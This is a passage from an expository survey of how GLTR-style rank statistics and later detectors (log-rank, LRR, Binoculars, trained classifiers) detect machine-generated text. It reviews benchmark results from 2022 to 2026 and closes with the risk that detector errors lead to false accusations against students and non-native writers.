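The rank counts did far better in a test by Pu, Sarwar and colleagues (2022), in *Deepfake Text Detection*. They used GLTR's published code to count how many tokens were among the detection model's top 10, 100 and 1,000 predictions. They then trained a logistic regression on these counts, using 4,000 human web texts and 4,000 texts generated by the full-size GPT-2 with k = 40 and a temperature of 0.7. With the same GPT-2 as the detection model, the classifier had an F1 score of 98.5% and an AUC of 0.998. (F1 combines the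 share of machine texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are machine-generated.) With BERT as the detection model, F1 fell to 79.6% and the AUC to 0.865.

Human and machine texts were similar in genre here, as in Ippolito's study, so the near-perfect AUC makes it more likely that something was wrong with Ippolito's figure of 0.52 for top-k text. The 50-bucket result also suggests a problem with that figure. The first bucket covers all of the top 1,000 ranks, so this method should separate top-k text from human text less well than a count of words outside the top 100, yet it scored much higher. The 0.87 from GLTR's original test was probably too low for cases where the detection model also generated the text and the sampling strongly favoured likely words.

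Pu and colleagues also tested six detectors, two of them based on GLTR, under less favourable conditions, using text from four online services and text generated with altered sampling schemes. Many became much less accurate. Changing the sampling scheme alone defeated many of them, and detectors that had learned the traces of a particular scheme were easier to evade.

Cano and Bojar (2020), in *Human or Machine*, proposed using GLTR's statistics to rate text generators by how human their output looks. Their score averages the ratio of each word's probability to that of the top prediction:

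F = (1/n) Σᵢ p(x̂ᵢ) / max p(w)

where n is the number of words and the maximum runs over all words w that could stand at position i. A text counts as human if F is below a threshold, which they expected to lie between 0.35 and 0.45, and a generator's rating is the share of its texts that pass. They had not yet tested the proposal, and they acknowledged that repeated or ungrammatical words could easily fool it. Shane's incoherent biographies would probably have earned a high rating.

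In *Unsupervised and Distributional Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2021), Gallé, Rozen and colleagues argued that judging one document at a time was the wrong task, because the danger lay in large volumes of generated text. They noted that GLTR considers only single words, whereas generated text also repeats longer phrases too often. A phrase such as "In the latter part of the" becomes suspicious only when it keeps recurring across a collection. Their method found strings of at least 20 characters that occurred three or more times, treated the documents containing them as probably machine-written, and trained a group of classifiers on these rough labels.

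They tested this method on a collection that was half human text from old books and half GPT-2 continuations. When the method had a small set of known human documents to learn from, over 90% of the 5,000 documents it ranked most suspicious were machine-written when GPT-2 used top-k sampling, and over 80% when it used nucleus sampling. Without those examples, precision on nucleus-sampled text was around 80% for only the first 100 documents.

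## Rank statistics against ChatGPT and its successors, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Unlike GPT-2, which only continued a given opening, ChatGPT answered questions, and OpenAI had tuned it on human feedback about its answers. For GLTR to detect ChatGPT's text, its assumption that generators favour likely words had to hold for a much larger model trained differently.

### Full answers and single sentences

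Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, tested the assumption within two months. They collected 24,322 English questions from Reddit, Wikipedia and sets of medical and financial questions, with 58,546 human answers and 26,903 ChatGPT answers. They used the smallest GPT-2 to rank the tokens in each answer, counted how many fell into each of GLTR's four rank buckets, and trained a logistic regression on the counts. They also trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, to classify the text directly.

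The F1 scores below, which take account of both missed machine texts and false alarms, are percentages.

| Classifier and training texts | F1 on full answers | F1 on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Rank buckets, full answers | 98.26 | 71.58 |
| Rank buckets, sentences | 86.26 | 88.18 |
| Rank buckets, both | 95.97 | 86.45 |
| RoBERTa, full answers | 99.82 | 81.89 |
| RoBERTa, sentences | 99.40 | 98.43 |

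On full answers, the rank buckets did almost as well as RoBERTa, even though the detection model was nearly four years old and far smaller than ChatGPT. Single sentences were harder to classify because they average only about 25 tokens. If 18% of human-chosen tokens fall outside the top 10, as Garcés Arias and colleagues measured, a human-written sentence of that length contains four or five such tokens.

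Length may have affected the results in another way. Guo and colleagues describe the classifier's inputs as numbers of tokens rather than proportions, and ChatGPT's answers averaged 198 words, compared with 143 for people's. The inputs would therefore have partly reflected length, which would help on full answers but mislead a classifier trained on full answers and tested on sentences. In Chinese, the classifier trained on full answers scored 89.61 on full answers and 44.02 on sentences.

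The dataset also had a flaw. In *Multiscale Positive-Unlabeled Detection of AI-Generated Texts*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that the human answers had stray spaces before punctuation marks, while ChatGPT's did not. A rule that checked only for a space before a full stop had an F1 of 82.12 on sentences, slightly higher than RoBERTa trained on full answers. The spaces may have helped the rank buckets too, because a full stop after a space is a different token, and GPT-2 probably ranks that token lower. When Tian and colleagues ran a published version of the GLTR classifier, it scored 96.52 on full answers but only 40.19 on sentences.

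### Log-rank, LRR and Binoculars

Later detectors kept GLTR's basic idea but replaced the buckets with a single score. The simplest such score is the average rank, but a few very unlikely tokens can dominate it. Log-rank reduces their influence by averaging the logarithms of the ranks:

log-rank = (1/n) Σᵢ log rank(x̂ᵢ)

A low log-rank suggests machine text. In base 10, ranks of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 have log-ranks of 0, 1, 2 and 3. GLTR's colours change at the same powers of ten, so log-rank works much like a continuous version of its colour buckets.

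The likelihood to log-rank ratio, or LRR, combines GLTR's tests of probability and rank:

LRR = −Σᵢ log p(x̂ᵢ) / Σᵢ log rank(x̂ᵢ)

A token at rank 1 adds nothing to the denominator but still adds to the numerator unless the model gave it a probability of 1. Text full of top-ranked tokens therefore tends to have a high LRR.

Binoculars uses no ranks. It compares how surprising a text is with how surprising a language model would expect it to be, using two related models with probabilities q and r:

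B = Σᵢ −log q(x̂ᵢ) / Σᵢ Σ_w −r(w) log q(w)

The inner sum runs over all tokens w that could appear at position i. If the same model fills both roles, that sum is the entropy, which was 1.875 bits in the earlier kettle example. The word "stove", with a probability of 0.5, carries 1 bit of surprise and gives a ratio of 0.53, while "table", with a probability of 0.125, carries 3 bits and gives 1.6. Low ratios suggest machine text. Binoculars thus gives an unlikely word less weight where many words would fit, an adjustment that GLTR leaves to the reader.

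### GLTR on the RAID benchmark

In May 2024 Dugan and colleagues compared GLTR with eleven other detectors on RAID, a set of texts from eleven generators in eight genres, including news, recipes and poetry. Each generator used greedy decoding and unrestricted sampling, and the open models also produced versions with a repetition penalty. The researchers ran GLTR and Binoculars with their default detection models and did not train any detector on RAID's texts.

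The table gives the percentage of machine texts that three detectors caught at a false positive rate of 5%. RADAR is a neural classifier whose training included texts altered to fool it. The last column gives the average perplexity of each generator's text under the full-size GPT-2. Human writing had an average perplexity of 21.2.

| Generator | GLTR | RADAR | Binoculars | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
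| GPT-2 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 68.9 | 8.1 |
| GPT-3 | 85.1 | 88.6 | 99.2 | 8.1 |
| ChatGPT | 81.4 | 82.1 | 99.6 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 | 53.7 | 76.0 | 91.9 | 13.4 |
| Llama 2, chat version | 81.6 | 78.5 | 97.6 | 9.8 |
| Mistral, base version | 49.1 | 54.1 | 62.3 | 17.9 |
| Mistral, chat version | 75.4 | 83.6 | 91.7 | 10.3 |
| MPT, base version | 35.4 | 58.0 | 45.2 | 66.9 |
| MPT, chat version | 52.5 | 76.5 | 70.8 | 56.3 |
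| All eleven generators | 62.6 | 70.9 | 79.6 | |

GLTR caught more of ChatGPT's texts than of GPT-2's, so it did not become steadily worse as generators improved. The comparison is not quite fair, however, because only GPT-2's texts included some written with a repetition penalty, which lowered detection rates by up to 38 percentage points.

The two versions of Mistral are easier to compare because both used the same settings. Tuning the model for chat raised GLTR's detection rate from 49.1% to 75.4% and lowered the text's perplexity from 17.9 to 10.3. Chat tuning can make text more predictable by training a model toward one careful style of answer. Guo and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers were formal and closely focused on the question, while people digressed, joked and used slang. ChatGPT also used fewer different words than people, despite writing longer answers, and often gave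 nearly the same answer when asked the same question again. But GPT-4's text was less predictable than ChatGPT's, and GLTR detected just over half of it.

Rewording a machine-written text lowered GLTR's detection rate further.

### A classifier fitted to GLTR's features

GLTR looks much stronger in a later test on RAID. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, fed the outputs of several older detectors to a logistic regression and compared them with Binoculars and their own method. These are the average error rates over RAID's eight genres:

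| Detector | Human texts wrongly flagged | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| GLTR features | 5.4% | 5.1% |
| Log-rank | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| LRR | 4.3% | 8.4% |
| Average rank | 20.8% | 12.4% |
| Binoculars | 0.5% | 1.7% |

The classifier using GLTR's features caught about 95% of machine texts, compared with 62.6% in the original benchmark at almost the same false positive rate. Training on labelled examples probably explains part of the difference. It lets a logistic regression learn a separate weight for each feature, whereas an off-the-shelf detector has to reduce the ranks to one score that hasn't been adjusted to the texts being tested.

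But the results for Binoculars suggest that the texts were also easier to detect. La Cava and Tagarelli did not fit Binoculars with a regression, yet it missed only 1.7% of machine texts in their test, against 20.4% in the original benchmark. They may have used fewer of the texts written with a repetition penalty, on which Binoculars does very badly. The 95% therefore can't be attributed to fitting alone. It is also weak evidence about current models, because RAID's generators date from 2023 or earlier.

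The poor result for average rank supports the use of logarithms or buckets.

### When the signal reverses

Two studies from October 2025 found conditions under which machine text looked less predictable than human text. In *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025) generated texts with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, under 37 sampling settings. They tested Binoculars rather than GLTR, in favourable conditions, using the generator as one of its two models. Human text had a perplexity of 14.3.

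| Sampling setting | Perplexity of the text | AUC of Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.992 |
| Nucleus sampling (p = 0.9) | 10.4 | 0.973 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 11.1 | 0.945 |
| Mild repetition penalty | 107.6 | 0.071 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 612.5 | 0.020 |

An AUC near zero means the detector separates the two kinds of text almost perfectly but labels them the wrong way round. Under the last two settings, the generator's words were less likely than a person's, so Binoculars scored its text as more human than human writing. Dubois and colleagues note that a second threshold, for suspiciously high scores, would fix this. GLTR's users would face the same problem. It is less of a danger in practice than the AUCs alone would imply, because temperatures above 1 and strong penalties often produced nonsense that a reader would notice.

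Imitating a particular author can also reverse the signal without making the text nonsensical. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*. They gave four large models one to three of a blogger's posts and had them continue another. They also further trained three smaller models on the works of seven authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain, and had them continue passages from the books. For comparison, they ran the detectors on an older collection of ordinary machine text.

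| Text and generator | AUC of log-rank | AUC of LRR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text, ChatGPT | 0.949 | 0.961 |
| Blog, Qwen2.5-72B | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Blog, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.754 | 0.670 |
| Blog, Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.713 | 0.672 |
| Blog, GPT-4o | 0.349 | 0.203 |
| Literature, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.385 | 0.457 |
| Literature, Phi-4 | 0.326 | 0.406 |
| Literature, Qwen3-4B | 0.104 | 0.194 |

With Qwen3-4B's literary imitations, log-rank scored the machine text as more human than the original in about 90% of pairs. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversals to stylistic features that indicate machine authorship in ordinary writing but human authorship in personalised writing. Another possible cause is that famous novels are common in training data, which would make the originals unusually easy for a detection model to predict, but that would not explain the result for GPT-4o on blogs. The blog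 results also depended heavily on the generator, since log-rank worked as well on Qwen2.5-72B's imitations as on ordinary ChatGPT text.

A reversed signal can still help detect machine-generated text, but only if the reader already knows it is reversed. Someone using GLTR to check a single text of uncertain origin cannot tell whether the signal is reversed.

### Mixed and edited text in 2026

By 2026 researchers were also testing detection on texts that people and models had written together. In *C-HAT-Bench*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 Chinese texts by people and had six models continue, partly replace, rewrite or recreate them. Log-rank had an AUC of 0.746 when a model continued the first 30 tokens of a human text, and 0.762 when a model wrote a whole text from a short description of the task. The AUC fell to between 0.62 and 0.65 when the model had replaced 15% to 35% of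 a text, and to 0.616 when it had thoroughly rewritten a human draft. Binoculars did better on continuations, at 0.874, but fell to 0.648 on thorough rewrites. Mixed texts are harder to detect because they keep some of the human writer's unlikely words.

*Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (Quaremba, Yan and colleagues, 2026) included a plain rank score among its comparisons. On four Wikipedia writing tasks, such as summarizing an article or changing its style, the score's AUC was between 0.46 and 0.56, which is close to guessing. On older text from RAID, its AUC was 0.22 for Llama and 0.32 for GPT-4. Values this far below 0.5 probably mean that the researchers used the score in the wrong direction. Reversing it would give AUCs of 0.78 and 0.68, which fits the other evidence that ranks still carried some information about those generators.

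The texts in the Wikipedia tasks contained enough evidence to detect machine writing, despite the poor results. Quaremba and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3-8B, the numbers the model computes while reading a text. Its AUC on the same four tasks was between 0.89 and 0.98.

### Detectors that learn from examples

Unlike GLTR, trained classifiers don't assume that machine text consists of likely words. They learn whatever features separate human from machine text in labelled examples. In the RAID benchmark, the commercial detector Originality had the highest overall detection rate, 85.0%. GPTZero, another commercial detector, caught 99.4% of ChatGPT's texts and 97.1% of GPT-4's but only 38.8% of GPT-2's. Dugan and colleagues found that detectors did best on the generators and genres they had seen in training.

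The main weakness of trained classifiers is their dependence on training data. Dubois and colleagues trained RoBERTa on text from a mixture of sampling settings, and its accuracy was at least 95% on every setting they tested. When they replaced the human texts in the test with news articles from a different source, accuracy fell to 72% on average, apparently because the classifier had learned features specific to one collection of human writing.

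In a related criticism, Fu, Guo and Li (2025) argue in *DetectAnyLLM* that earlier training methods taught a detector's language model to imitate particular generators rather than to distinguish human from machine text. Their benchmark contains texts written or revised by 17 generators, 13 of them proprietary. Detectors that had exceeded an AUC of 0.9 on earlier benchmarks did considerably worse on this one. Their own detector, trained directly to distinguish the two kinds of text, averaged 0.935 on one of the benchmark's two parts.

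One advantage GLTR keeps over such classifiers is that a reader can inspect its evidence word by word. This helps only if the reader knows what to look for. Guo and colleagues asked 17 volunteers to judge, without any tool, whether answers came from a human or ChatGPT. The eight frequent ChatGPT users identified 81% of the English answers correctly when shown one at a time, and 90% when shown a human answer and a ChatGPT answer side by side. The nine who had never heard of ChatGPT identified 48% of single answers correctly. The groups were small, but familiarity with a generator's output seems to have helped these readers a great deal.

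### The risk of false accusations

A false positive rate of 5% can lead to many wrong accusations. Suppose a school checks 200 essays, of which GPT-4 wrote 20. At the rates GLTR had in RAID, it would flag about 11 of the 20 machine-written essays and 9 of the 180 human-written ones, so almost half of the accused students would be innocent.

GLTR and its relatives measure predictability, so they are most likely to wrongly flag people whose own prose is predictable. Writers working in a second language may keep to common words and familiar constructions, which a language model rates as likely. Weixin Liang and colleagues found detectors biased against non-native writers of English, and Dugan and colleagues say their own results support this finding. Error rates also varied by genre in La Cava and Tagarelli's test, where the classifier with GLTR's features wrongly flagged 1.3% of human-written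 books, 7.2% of scientific abstracts and 10.7% of poems.

A threshold that gives 5% false positives on average can therefore give a much higher rate for a particular group or genre. A person accused because of a detector's result has few ways to prove they wrote the text. Dugan and colleagues oppose any use of detectors for discipline or punishment. Dubois and colleagues are less strict, but say a detector's result should never be the only basis for a decision against someone.
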